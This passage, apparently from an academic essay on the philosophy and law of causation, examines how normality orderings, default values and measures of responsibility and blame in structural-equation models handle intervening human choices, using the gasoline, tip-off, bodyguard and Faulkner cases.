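The typical value of AN, BC and BM is 0. This alone gives no way to compare Anne's fault with Bob's, and the paper avoids comparing different variables in its other examples. Here, in the paper's view, the law supplies a comparison through its grades of *mens rea*, or guilty mind. A person may be prudent and reasonable, negligent (she should have known of the risk), reckless (she knew of it and acted anyway) or intentional (she meant the harm). Conduct is less typical the further along this scale it falls. The paper ranks Bob's carelessness as the most typical of the three faults, Anne's negligence next, and Bob's malice as the least typical.

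The table gives the actual world in each version and the best witness for each candidate cause.

| Version | World | BM | BC | BT | AN | AS | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless Bob | actual | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careless Bob | witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless Bob | witness for Bob's carelessness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Malicious Bob | actual | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
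| Malicious Bob | witness for Anne's negligence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious Bob | witness for Bob's malice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When Bob is careless, each witness contains only one of the two faults. Both witnesses are therefore more normal than the actual world, so Anne's negligence and Bob's carelessness are both causes. The witness for Anne's negligence is the more normal of the two because its only fault is Bob's carelessness, which is milder than her negligence, so her negligence is the better cause.

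When Bob is malicious, each witness again removes a fault and is more normal than the actual world. Anne's negligence and Bob's malice are therefore both causes, or as Halpern and Hitchcock put it, "our revised theory judges that both are actual causes". The witness for Anne's negligence still contains Bob's malice, the worst fault in the story, so it ranks below the witness for his malice. The only effect of making Bob malicious is that he ranks above Anne instead of below her.

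They set out to model the legal judgment that Anne "is not considered a cause". Halpern later described the example as an instance of the doctrine of intervening causes that normality can capture, but the model only changes how the causes are ranked and does not exclude Anne as a cause.

One could try to use the ranking to exclude causes by counting only the best one. Rosenberg and Glymour describe graded causation this way in their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, as selecting the candidates with the most normal witness. Anne would then be a cause when Bob is careless but not when he is malicious, as the legal rule requires. But careless Bob would no longer be a cause of a fire he started with his own cigarette, and nothing in Hart and Honoré's rule excuses him.

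The order also depends on a debatable choice about where to place Bob's carelessness on the *mens rea* scale. "Careless" is not a grade on that scale, and if Bob ought to have noticed the gasoline, he was negligent too. The two faults would then be equally atypical, and Anne and careless Bob would tie. If their faults were not compared, the witnesses would be incomparable and the model would not rank the two agents in either version. The scale does not affect whether Anne's negligence is a cause at all.

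### Why a wrongful first act stays a cause

The result for Anne holds for any first act that is atypical, that depends on nothing else in the model, and without which the harm would not have occurred. If we replace the act with its typical alternative and hold nothing else fixed, the harm disappears, so the resulting world is a candidate witness. Every other variable that depends only on exogenous variables keeps its actual value, and every variable further along follows its equation, as in the actual world. The two worlds differ in typicality only at the first act, where the witness is more typical. This makes the witness more normal than the actual world, so the act is a cause.

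This argument does not depend on the second agent's freedom, knowledge or motives. If Bob is malicious in the actual world, he is equally malicious in the witness, so his malice does not affect the comparison. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock note that the law sometimes treats a third party's deliberate malicious act as an "abnormal" intervention. In their framework, marking Bob's act as abnormal makes Bob a better cause but cannot remove Anne as a cause.

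Ranking the ways in which a decision might depend on what came before does not help either. Halpern and Hitchcock try this with a story about two bodyguards who want credit for foiling a poisoning. One puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the other adds poison only once the antidote is there. They rank three response types for the second bodyguard, from most to least typical: never adding poison, adding it only after the antidote, and adding it regardless. The antidote then no longer counts as a cause of the victim's survival, because its witness requires a bodyguard who poisons an unprotected drink. The same ranking applied to the tip-off would make a man who never attacks more typical than one who attacks if told. But silencing the informant does not change the man's response type, so it does not make him any less normal.

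One way to make the second agent matter is to let the typical behaviour of one variable depend on the value of another. Halpern and Hitchcock allow this when discussing a dam that holds in heavy rain, so that a dam break could be typical in a storm and atypical otherwise. If gasoline left lying about similarly makes malicious fires typical, Bob's malice is typical in the actual world but atypical in the witness, where there is no gasoline. The witness is then more normal than the actual world in Anne's conduct but less normal in Bob's, so the two are incomparable and Anne's negligence no longer counts as a cause. This breaks the causal chain in the wrong case, because Anne escapes when someone was likely to exploit her spill. Hart and Honoré kept the chain intact when people are known to exploit an opportunity, and Feinberg thought an expectable act the least able to break it.

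Anne still counts as a cause because the definition compares the witness with an actual world that contains the same malice. Under an absolute standard, a witness containing a malicious agent would never count, however abnormal the actual world was. Anne's witness would then fail when Bob is malicious and pass when he is careless. A briber would remain a cause if the bribe gave the attacker his motive, since without the bribe there would be no malice. This is the pattern Hart and Honoré wanted. *Causality Without Causal Models* allows such a rule, because its general definition treats the set of possible witnesses as a parameter. But a modeller who adopted it would be writing the legal doctrine into the definition rather than deriving these verdicts from normality.

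The argument about wrongful acts covers only but-for causes. Suppose a second informant will tip exactly when the first does not, so that T₂ = 1 − T₁. The first informant's tip then has a witness only if the second also stays silent, which breaks that equation. If breaking it counts as atypical, the witness is more normal than the actual world in one respect and less normal in another, and the first informant's tip doesn't count as a cause, however wrongful it is. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this in a parallel case with a backup assassin by treating it as typical for the backup not to poison anyone, even when the first assassin has failed to act. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports a similar difficulty in a case where one agent acts after observing another. Under a plausible normality ordering, nothing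 in that case counts as an actual cause by any of the three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, although there is arguably one.

### The tip-off when telling is typical

The ordering can exclude a first act that was typical. Suppose the informant is a neighbour, and a man at the door asks which house the victim lives in. People ordinarily answer such questions, so the typical value of T is 1. The typical value of M, the man's hostility, is 0. As before, K = min(T, M) and H = K, and in the actual world all four variables are 1.

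The only possible witness for the tip is the world with T = 0, M = 1, K = 0 and H = 0. The neighbour's behaviour is less typical there than in the actual world, the man is equally hostile, and the attack and the injury follow their equations in both. This makes the witness less normal than the actual world, so the tip is not a cause of the harm. The witness for the man's hostility, with T = 1 and M = 0, is more normal than the actual world, so his hostility is a cause.

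Counting attacks and injuries as atypical in their own right would still not make the neighbour a cause. The witness world would then be more typical than the actual world in K and H but less typical in T. That would make the two worlds incomparable, and an incomparable world does not qualify as a witness. The neighbour would become a cause only if the modeller also ranked the absence of an attack above the ordinary practice of answering questions.

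The hostile man's freedom has nothing to do with this result, though it looks like the one a lawyer would want, since he is responsible for the harm and the neighbour is not. Suppose a gang has threatened to kill the man unless he attacks, and M = 1 means that he is under that threat. His act is then no longer voluntary in Hart and Honoré's sense, but the witness for the tip is still less normal than the actual world, so the neighbour is still not a cause. Suppose instead that the man is entirely free, and that the informant is a clerk at a women's refuge who gives out the address in breach of a duty of confidence. The typical value of T becomes 0, the witness becomes more normal than the actual world, and the tip is a cause.

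| Attacker | Telling | Is the tip a cause under the extended definition? | Does Hart and Honoré's rule break the chain, if the tip is only an opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts freely | typical | no | yes |
| acts freely | wrongful | yes | yes |
| acts under threat | typical | no | no |
| acts under threat | wrongful | yes | no |

The two approaches agree when a free attacker is paired with a blameless informant and when a threatened attacker is paired with a wrongful informant. They differ in the other two rows because the extended definition depends on the informant's conduct and the legal rule depends on the attacker's.

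The same exemption appears in cases with no second agent. Halpern considers a seat belt that breaks in a crash. The belt could count as a cause of a death if it fell short of the legal standard, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme forces, people would blame the circumstances of the accident. Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, reach the corresponding conclusion about an administrative assistant, who is allowed to take pens, and a professor, who is not, when they take the last pens from a receptionist's desk. Under the extended definition, only the professor's act is a cause of the receptionist later having nothing to write with, because a world in which the assistant takes no pen is less normal than the actual one. The example comes from an experiment on how norms affect causal judgment, a line of work that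 Knobe and Shapiro have extended to intervening causes in law.

Beckers and Vennekens object to using a single ordering for what is frequent and what is right. This matters for informants because telling can be common but forbidden, or permitted but rare. They represent frequency by probabilities and norms by separate, corrected probabilities for how people ought to behave. In the pen story, the professor has a probability of 0.7 of taking a pen, but the modeller applies the norm by replacing this with a value close to zero when comparing worlds. A clerk who gives out addresses every day, against the rules, would likewise remain a cause. But a neighbour who was free to answer would also be a cause if she belonged to a community where hardly anyone talks to strangers, because no norm corrects the low probability of her answering. Silence would be more typical for her, so she would count as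 a cause of the attack without having done anything wrong.

### Halpern's later versions

The chapter on graded causation and normality in Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016) has a section on legal doctrines of intervening causes. Halpern prefers the modified definition of actual cause in this book and, according to Rosenberg and Glymour, first combines it with the requirement that a witness be at least as normal as the actual world. The result for Anne does not change, because her witness holds nothing fixed, and so is available under the modified definition too, and it is still more normal than a world with both her negligence and Bob's malice. Halpern and Hitchcock had warned that their treatment of legal causation, unlike their other examples, probably depended on the details of the 2005 definition, but their treatment of Anne's and Bob's faults does not.

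The book's alternative approach ranks sets of contexts instead of single worlds. Roughly, the contexts in which the witness's facts hold must together be at least as normal as those in which the cause and the outcome both occur. Contexts in which Anne is careful and there is no fire easily meet that test against contexts in which she is negligent and there is a fire, so her negligence is a cause on this approach as well.

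Another proposal, from Halpern, comes closer to breaking the causal chain at a deliberate decision. In his example, person A moves a switch to the left or to the right. Person B sees this and moves a second switch to the same side because she wants to light a bulb that lights only if the switches match. Halpern thinks that B's action is intuitively a cause of the light and A's is not. He proposes comparing how far each witness departs from normality. To show that A's action is a cause, one must change A's switch and also hold B's where it was, against her own equation. Only B's switch has to change to show that her action is a cause, so the departure is smaller and B counts as the better cause.

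B acts deliberately in response to A, as the attacker responds to the informant. A ranks low in this comparison because B would have matched either position, so the light never depended on A's choice. But the victim's safety does depend on the informant's silence. The witness for the tip needs only one change and violates no equation, so the proposal gives no reason to prefer the attacker.

Rosenberg and Glymour raise the opposite worry, that the second agent may not count as a cause. A gang leader orders a henchman to join him in killing an enemy, and both of them shoot. Either shot would be fatal, and the henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. Under the modified definition, the leader's shot is a cause of the death. The henchman's shot is not even part of a cause, because the enemy dies without it, and there is no need to change both shots when changing the leader's alone would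 prevent the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable" and find that normality does not clearly repair it. Requiring witnesses to be normal enough does not add a witness where the definition allows none.

### A chain that ends in suicide

Grading applies more naturally to long causal chains, where courts stop counting an act as a cause of its more remote effects. Halpern and Hitchcock use the example of Regina v. Faulkner, an Irish case from 1877. In their account, a lit match aboard a ship ignited a cask of rum and the ship burned. The insurer Lloyd's suffered a large loss, and a financially ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court held that the negligent lighting of the match was not a cause of his death in the legally relevant sense.

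The model has nine variables. Five stand for conditions given in the story: the match (M), rum near the match (R), further flammable material (F), the ship's being insured by Lloyd's (LI) and the executive's mental instability (EU). The other four stand for the rum igniting (RI), the ship's destruction (SD), the loss to Lloyd's (LL) and the suicide (ES). Their equations are RI = min(M, R), SD = min(RI, F), LL = min(SD, LI) and ES = min(LL, EU).

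All nine variables are 1 in the actual world, and each of the five conditions has a typical value of 0. Every link from the match to the loss is a but-for cause of the suicide, but the links differ in how many atypical conditions must remain in their best witnesses.

| Candidate cause | Atypical conditions left in its best witness | Number |
|---|---|---|
| the match (M = 1) | rum, flammable material, insurance, instability | 4 |
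| the rum igniting (RI = 1) | flammable material, insurance, instability | 3 |
| the ship's destruction (SD = 1) | insurance, instability | 2 |
| the loss to Lloyd's (LL = 1) | instability | 1 |

Halpern and Hitchcock work out the rows for the match and the loss, and the two rows between them follow in the same way. If the rum or any of the other conditions were absent, the match would make no difference to whether the executive killed himself, so the witness for the match has to keep them all. The witness for the loss needs to keep only his instability. The loss is therefore the best cause of the suicide and the match the worst. The match still counts as a cause because its witness is more normal than the actual world, which contains all five atypical conditions. As in the gasoline story, the account gives a low rank to a cause that the court excluded.

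The last link in this chain is also a person's decision to do harm, here to himself. The match is a weaker cause than the loss because of the unusual conditions between them, which arose by chance. The executive's decision doesn't contribute to this difference, because his instability is part of every witness. If rum, flammable cargo and insurance with Lloyd's were all typical of ships, the match and the loss would have the same best witness and rank equally as causes, even though the chain would be just as long.

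Halpern and Hitchcock relate this to what the philosopher David Lewis called sensitive causation. Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that wins one candidate a job. The runner-up takes a post elsewhere, displacing someone who then moves to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child who later dies. Lewis thought the letter was a cause of the death, but only through an elaborate set of circumstances. Several people make free choices along the way, and a normality ordering would reflect those choices only to the extent that they were unusual.

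The weakening depends on which definition of actual cause is used. The witness for the loss sets the match, the rum, the flammable material and the insurance to 0, values they did not actually have, which the 2005 definition permits and the modified one does not. Rosenberg and Glymour find Halpern's book ambiguous on whether this restriction still applies once he adds normality, and conclude that it should. If it does, the only witness left for the loss is a world in which an insured ship burns and Lloyd's loses nothing. That world violates the equation for LL and is no more normal in any other respect, so it is less normal than the actual world unless the modeller makes an exception. The loss then no longer counts as a cause while the match still does, which is the reverse of what the example was meant to show. In the gasoline story, Bob's throw would also no longer count as a cause, because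 its witness would require malicious Bob to stand beside the gasoline and keep his cigarette. Only his malice would remain as a cause.

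## Default values for decisions and the modeller's freedom to set them

Some accounts of causation label each value of each variable as default or deviant, instead of ranking whole worlds. The default is roughly the value we would expect if nothing interfered, and for a decision it is usually to do nothing. These labels don't break the causal chain at a later agent's decision either. But they can affect whether the earlier act counts as a cause, and the modeller has considerable freedom in choosing them.

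### Self-contained networks

*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) defines a default value as the one we would expect without any information about intervening causes. Being alive is a default because people stay alive unless something kills them. For human acts, Hitchcock's rule of thumb is that voluntary bodily motion is deviant and lack of motion is the default. Talking, attacking and throwing a cigarette are therefore deviant, however common they are.

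Hitchcock adapts Leibniz's principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and applies it only to deviant values. A variable should take its default value if all the variables it directly depends on take theirs. He uses this principle to decide when the but-for test is reliable. The network connecting X to Y consists of X, Y and every variable on a path from X to Y. The network is self-contained if, with everything outside it held at its actual value, each variable after X takes its default value whenever the variables it depends on within the network take theirs. Hitchcock proposes that but-for dependence is necessary and sufficient for causation in a self-contained network, though he claims with certainty only that people are strongly inclined to judge that way.

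In one case of omission, an assassin poisons a victim, and a bodyguard who has an antidote does not give it. The death depends on the bodyguard's inaction, but inaction is her default and death is a deviant outcome, so the network connecting them is not self-contained. Hitchcock calls this dependence "parasitic" because it exists only as a result of the poisoning, and he leaves open whether it is genuine causation.

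In the tip-off story, K = min(T, M) and H = K. The network from the tip to the harm contains T, K and H, while the man's hostility M lies outside it and stays at 1. If the informant is silent, there is no attack and no harm, so every variable takes its default value. The network is self-contained, the harm depends on the tip, and the tip is a cause. The verdict may change if the modeller chooses other defaults:

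| Default for the informant | Default for the hostile man | Is the network self-contained? | Status of the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| silence | not attacking | yes | cause |
| silence | attacking | no | parasitic |
| telling | not attacking | no | parasitic |
| telling | attacking | no | parasitic |

Only the first row follows Hitchcock's rule about bodily motion. A neighbour who answers an ordinary question is therefore a cause on Hitchcock's account, although she is not one under the normality ordering. The second row might describe a man so violent that everyone expects him to attack. The link between this man's informant and the harm is then merely parasitic, contrary to Feinberg's view of expectable acts.

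Anne's causal status depends on how much of Bob's decision the model includes. In the three-variable model, the network from spill to fire contains only those two variables, and the spill is a cause. In Halpern and Hitchcock's six-variable model, Bob's throw depends partly on whether there is gasoline, so the throw belongs to the network. If Anne spills nothing, Bob still throws his cigarette. Because that throw is deviant, the network is not self-contained, and the fire's dependence on her negligence becomes parasitic. If we count throwing away a cigarette as a smoker's default, she is a full cause again. The same holds whether Bob is careless or malicious.

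### Hall's reductions

Ned Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007) uses defaults only when an act fails the but-for test, since an act that passes is a cause. For an act that fails, Hall considers "reductions" of the situation, variations in which every variable has either its actual value or its default value. The act is still a cause if, in some reduction, the act and the harm both occur and the harm depends on the act.

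The tip passes the but-for test, so it is a cause whatever the defaults are. The defaults matter if a second informant is ready to talk if the first does not. Let R be 1 if the second informant is ready, so that T₂ = min(R, 1 − T₁). The default for R is presumably 0, since most people are not ready to give out a stranger's address. Setting R to 0 gives a reduction in which the attack depends on the first tip, so the first tip is a cause. But if the second informant is an official whose job is to answer such questions, a modeller could make readiness the default. No reduction would then remove her, and the first tip would not be a cause. The attacker's free choice plays no part in either result.

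### Defaults that depend on circumstances

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, objects that Hitchcock and Hall give each variable a normal setting, when what is normal often depends on context. Suppose a hospital with 100 doctors assigns one of them to a patient, Billy, and nobody treats him. We want to say that only the assigned doctor's omission caused Billy to stay sick. Giving every doctor the same default for "treats Billy" cannot produce this result.

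Halpern's solution, an early version of the normality ordering, ranks every world, with higher ranks for less normal worlds. The world in which Billy has no assigned doctor and nobody treats him has rank 0. Worlds in which his assigned doctor treats him have rank 1, those in which he has an assigned doctor but nobody treats him have rank 2, and those in which a different doctor treats him have rank 3. The actual world has rank 2, and a witness counts only if its rank is no higher than that. The witness for the assigned doctor's omission has rank 1 and therefore counts, while the witnesses for the other doctors' omissions have rank 3 and do not.

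Suppose each atypical choice in the tip-off case adds 1 to a world's rank. Then a wrongful tip is a cause and an ordinary one is not, as under the later ordering. If the informant's choice has no default, so that telling and silence are equally normal, the two worlds tie and the tip is still a cause, because Halpern allows ties. He allows them because a stricter rule would imply that no voter caused A's victory when A beats B by six votes to five and all voting patterns are equally normal.

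With numerical ranks, the modeller also has to make decisions that the later partial ordering avoids. If the attack and the injury each add 1 as well, the actual world in the neighbour's case has rank 3 and the witness has rank 2, so the neighbour becomes a cause. Under the partial ordering, these two worlds are incomparable and she is not a cause.

### The two bodyguards

Hitchcock's story of the two bodyguards shows why a default may have to cover how a choice depends on earlier events. Assistant Bodyguard adds the antidote, and his friend Buddy then adds the poison to help Assistant win a promotion. It seems wrong to say that the antidote caused the victim to survive, since Buddy would not have added the poison if Assistant had not added the antidote.

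Let G be 1 if Assistant adds the antidote, P be 1 if Buddy adds the poison, and D be 1 if the victim dies. Then P = G and D = min(P, 1 − G). Under the 2005 definition of actual cause, the antidote is a cause of survival because the victim dies when a modeller holds P at 1 and sets G to 0. Fixed defaults do not exclude this witness because, judged value by value, it is more normal than what happened. Poison is added in both cases, which is deviant, but only the witness has the default value for the antidote, which is to leave it out.

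Hitchcock's own account avoids the problem. When G is 0, P and D are 0 too, so the network is self-contained, and the victim's survival does not depend on the antidote.

Halpern and Hitchcock's later treatment represents Buddy's response types with a variable for his intentions and excludes the witness by ranking those types. To poison an unprotected drink, Buddy must either have the least typical intention, which is to add poison regardless, or act against his actual intention and so violate his equation. Either makes the witness less typical in that respect, so the antidote is not a cause.

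Halpern had earlier proposed a more radical change, which was to replace the equation P = G with a statement of normality that Buddy does not normally add poison if Assistant does not add the antidote. He doubts that Assistant's act caused Buddy to add the poison, and suggests that it "set up a circumstance where Buddy was willing to put it in".

This distinction between causing a choice and providing a circumstance for it resembles Hart and Honoré's distinction between inducement and opportunity. If we treat the tip-off the same way, the man's attack no longer depends on the tip in the equations, although it remains abnormal for him to attack without one. The tip then causes neither the attack nor the harm, so the causal chain breaks at a willing agent's decision. But this model, like one that makes the attack a root variable, falsely implies that the man would have attacked without the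 tip. Treating a bribe this way would also exonerate the briber.

### Choosing the default to fit the verdict

In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that normality may give a modeller too much freedom. Anyone who wants to deny that one event caused another can rank the actual world as more normal than every witness. The informant's lawyer could call telling typical and the victim's lawyer could call it atypical, and each would get the verdict they want from the same equations.

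They reply that a modeller has to justify a default, and that opponents can criticise it. Some of the evidence comes from psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about an accident involving a Mr Jones, who usually leaves work at 5:30 but sometimes leaves early to run errands. His usual departure time affected which alternatives people considered when they thought about the accident's causes. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that people with different moral views about abortion also differed on how abnormal it was to take insufficient care of a fetus, which could lead them to disagree about what caused a miscarriage.

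The law supplies its own standards, such as legislation, the terms of a contract and, in tort, the conduct of a reasonable person. If a pedestrian crossing legally jumps out of the way of a car and injures a bystander, he is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too.

These criteria help set the default for the informant's decision. A neighbour who answers a polite question acts as a reasonable person might, whereas a clerk who reveals a confidential address does not. But the criteria don't determine which norm should prevail when norms conflict, as when clerks routinely break the confidentiality rule. Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect the criteria always to select one correct theory of normality.

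The default for the attacker's choice is usually clear, because law and morality both make attacking deviant. But with that default, the tip remains a cause on Hitchcock's account. The reasonable-person standard could even reverse the legal rule. A reasonable person might give in to a gang that threatened to kill him, so a modeller could treat attacking under such a threat as the default. On Hitchcock's account, the informant's link to the harm would then be parasitic if the attacker acted under duress and fully causal if he acted freely.

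### Better variables instead of defaults

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue in *Cause without Default* (2017) that causal models do not need defaults. They think the examples that seem to require defaults use badly chosen models. McDonald reports that they also consider a normality parameter untenable and psychologically implausible.

In the case of the assassin who decides not to poison the coffee, the normality ordering excluded the bodyguard's antidote as a cause of survival. Halpern (2014) shows in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* how an additional variable can exclude it instead. Let P and G again stand for the poison and the antidote, and let N be 1 if the antidote actually neutralises some poison, so that N = min(P, G) and D = min(P, 1 − N). In the actual case N is 0, since there was no poison to neutralise.

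To show that the antidote is a cause, a modeller has to suppose that there was poison. The 2005 definition then requires that the victim still survive with the antidote present and N returned to its actual value of 0. But with poison present and none of it neutralised, the victim dies. The antidote is therefore no longer a cause, and the modeller reaches this result without judging whether poisoning coffee is normal.

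Halpern accepts this treatment as arguably better than an appeal to normality, but he does not accept the general conclusion. Normality also allows him to grade causes, and people seem to rely on it in their judgments. He proves that adding variables can always replace the 2005 revision to the Halpern–Pearl definition. He has no corresponding theorem for normality, and thinks there may be cases that no number of extra variables can handle.

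Adding variables cannot break the causal chain in either of our two stories. Halpern calls a larger model a conservative extension of a smaller one if the original variables still respond to one another in the same way. He proves that every counterfactual about the original variables then keeps its truth value. So if there would have been no fire without Anne's spill, that stays true however many variables we add in this way for what Bob noticed, wanted or decided. Her spill remains a but-for cause, and so an actual cause under each version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

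This also means it does not matter here how many acceptable models a causal claim must hold in. As McDonald explains, Blanchard and Schaffer count one event as a cause of another if it is a cause in at least one acceptable model, while Hall requires it to be a cause in all of them. By the but-for test, the spill and the tip are causes on either standard.

### Verdicts that change with the model

In *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021), J. Dmitri Gallow requires a verdict to stay the same when we remove an inessential variable from a correct model, which is more stability than most accounts provide. Hitchcock's account can fail this test. If attacking is the hostile man's default, the tip's link to the harm is parasitic. But if we leave out the attack and write H = min(T, M), the network contains only the tip and the harm, and the tip is a full cause. Hitchcock accepts that the choice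 of model is partly pragmatic, so this may not trouble him.

Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* keeps the distinction between default and deviant values and includes it in the causal model alongside the equations. Invariance limits how a theory may use a default once someone has set it, but it does not determine whether a free choice should count as default or deviant.

Halpern examines how unstable verdicts can be as variables are added to a model. Suppose an accomplice has already given the hostile man the address when the informant calls. In a model with variables only for the tip and the attack, the attack happens whatever the informant does, so the tip is not a cause. Now add a variable J, which is 1 if the accomplice has supplied the address, and let K = max(T, J). Under the 2005 definition, a modeller can set J to 0. The attack then depends on the tip, so the tip becomes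 a cause. Finally, add a variable L, which is 1 if the man relies on the informant's tip, as he does only if the accomplice has not supplied the address. Then L = min(T, 1 − J) and K = max(J, L). In the actual case L is 0, which excludes the tip as a cause in the same way that N excluded the antidote.

Each model is a conservative extension of the one before, yet the answer changes from no to yes and back to no. Halpern proves that the answer can alternate forever in such a sequence. This does not alarm him in practice, since people rarely discover many new features that matter.

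Taking normality into account restores some stability to causal verdicts. Halpern proves that a single event that is not a cause will not become one in a conservative extension if the extension preserves the relevant normality comparisons and "respects the equations" for the new variables. An extension respects the equations if no world in which a new variable departs from its equation is at least as normal as the actual world. For a candidate cause made up of several events, the verdict can change from "not a cause" to "cause" at most once.

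Halpern calls the second condition strong because it treats what actually happened to the new variables as the normal situation. He thinks it is often reasonable, since variables left out of a model usually take their expected values. If the man had found the address in a public directory, as anyone might, the condition could hold, and adding that fact to the model would not make the tip a cause. But the accomplice's disclosure was a wrongful choice. A world in which she kept quiet is more normal in that respect, so the condition fails. If the informant's tip was wrongful too, the witness in which both stay silent is more normal than the actual world, and adding the accomplice to the model makes the tip a cause. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on treating the accomplice's decision as normal, which its proof assumes.

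## Degrees of responsibility and blame along a chain

Normality rankings and default values affect whether the first act counts as a cause. Other definitions apply once the act is counted as a cause, and measure how much responsibility or blame the first actor bears. In most of them, a later choice reduces her responsibility or blame only if that choice was hard to foresee, whether or not it was free.

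### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give an act a degree of responsibility of 0 if it is not a cause of the outcome. If it is a cause, its degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on the act. In their election example, if a candidate wins by six votes to five, any one of her voters could have reversed the result by switching, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If she wins by eleven votes to none, five other people must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6.

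When two huntsmen fire at once, a modeller must remove one shot before the death depends on the other, so each man's degree of responsibility is 1/2. In the gasoline story, the fire depends on both Anne's spill and Bob's throw without any other change, so each has degree 1/(0 + 1) = 1, whether Bob is careless or malicious. The informant and the attacker also have degree 1 each. The measure divides responsibility among redundant causes but not among successive ones, however long the chain, so the match that set the ship on fire has degree 1 for the insurance executive's suicide.

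Chockler and Halpern cite the principle in American tort law that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Their measure conflicts with this principle when causes are redundant, since it halves the responsibility of the huntsmen, whom courts would hold fully liable. It also assigns Anne full responsibility, although Hart and Honoré's rule would excuse her.

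Chockler and Halpern seem to expect a lower score for a first actor in Anne's position. In a case they take from Hart and Honoré, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The fire is about to go out when B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. If B would not have started a fire without seeing A's, they write, A is a cause, but with a degree of only 1/2. They give no equations, but the natural ones are B = A and F = min(A, B). Under do(A = 0) there is no oil and no forest fire, so k = 0 and A's degree is 1. They also assign 1/2 to each of two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, although removing either load would have saved the porch. The formula cannot split responsibility between two necessary causes, though it is natural to want to.

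The formula changes slightly under the modified definition of actual cause, which allows several events to form one cause. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses 1/k, where k now counts the events in the cause plus the variables held fixed. The two versions give different values when a second informant would talk if the first did not.

| Case | Candidate cause | Degree (2004 version) | Degree (2017 version) |
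|---|---|---|---|
| two huntsmen | either shot | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| gasoline | Anne's spill | 1 | 1 |
| gasoline | Bob's throw | 1 | 1 |
| tip-off | the tip | 1 | 1 |
| tip-off with a second informant ready | the first tip | 1 | 1/2 |

In the last row, a modeller has to hold the second informant's silence fixed. The 2017 version counts this step, but the 2004 version does not, because the silence actually happened.

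A later agent's choice can reduce the first actor's degree of responsibility if that choice would have produced the outcome without him. Alechina and colleagues study team plans in which an agent performs a task only if earlier tasks have made it possible and the agent intends to do it. This condition has the same form as K = min(T, M). In one of their examples, a contractor fails to do some preparatory work, so a second contractor cannot lay cables, and the first also fails to surface the road. If the second contractor was willing to lay the cables, the first has degree 1 for the failure of the project and the second has degree 0. If the second was unwilling, the cause consists of three failures, and the second contractor's degree is 1/3. Under the paper's rule for agents with several tasks, the first contractor's degree then falls to 2/3. The second contractor's unwillingness matters because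 it would have stopped the project even if the first had done everything, whereas the attacker's hostility would have harmed nobody without the tip.

Halpern combines the degree of responsibility with the normality ordering by counting only witnesses at least as normal as the actual world. The neighbour who answers a polite question then has degree 0, and the clerk who reveals a confidential address has degree 1. A but-for cause can only have one of these two degrees. Halpern also considers replacing 1/(k + 1) with 1/2^k, so that responsibility falls faster as causes become more redundant, but this also gives 1 when k = 0.

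Some evidence suggests that people divide responsibility in roughly this way. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found in 2010 that Chockler and Halpern's account predicted how participants allocated responsibility for group outcomes better than competing models did. The goal of the 2026 paper is a measure that also falls when the path from a cause to its effect becomes less reliable. An informant's responsibility would then be lower if the attacker were unpredictable, but it would also be lower if the bomb were unreliable.

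### Blame as expected responsibility

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame for an agent who doesn't know them all. They list the situations the agent considers possible before acting, with a probability for each, and calculate the degree of responsibility the act would have in each. The degree of blame is the average of these degrees, weighted by the probabilities.

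Suppose Anne thinks there is a probability of 0.02 that someone will throw a flame onto the gasoline. If someone does, her spill has degree 1 for the fire. If nobody does, there is no fire and the degree is 0. Her blame is therefore

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02.

Now suppose Anne knows that Bob is waiting nearby with a lit cigarette and will certainly throw it. Her blame is 1 × 1 = 1. Even if Bob acts with complete freedom and full knowledge, his act does not reduce her blame, because she can predict it. If 0.02 were the probability of a lightning strike instead of an unpredictable person's act, her blame would still be 0.02. These results fit Feinberg's view of expectable acts but conflict with Hart and Honoré's choice principle, under which even a probable act can break the chain.

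Blame in this sense depends only on Anne's beliefs before she spills the gasoline, so it is the same whatever Bob does later and whether or not there is a fire.

An agent's degree of blame for an outcome can be very different from their degree of responsibility. In a firing squad of ten, only one marksman has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet has degree of blame 1 and degree of responsibility 0.

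The degree of blame also depends on whose beliefs we use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. Relative to the doctor's actual beliefs, his blame for a patient's death is 0. A lawyer could argue that he should have known and checked the patient's blood pressure, and his blame would be high relative to the beliefs he should have had. Anne's lawyer and the victim's lawyer could likewise argue about how likely she should have thought a fire was. If we use the beliefs of a reasonable person, who would have put the probability at 0.2, her blame is 0.2 whatever she actually thought.

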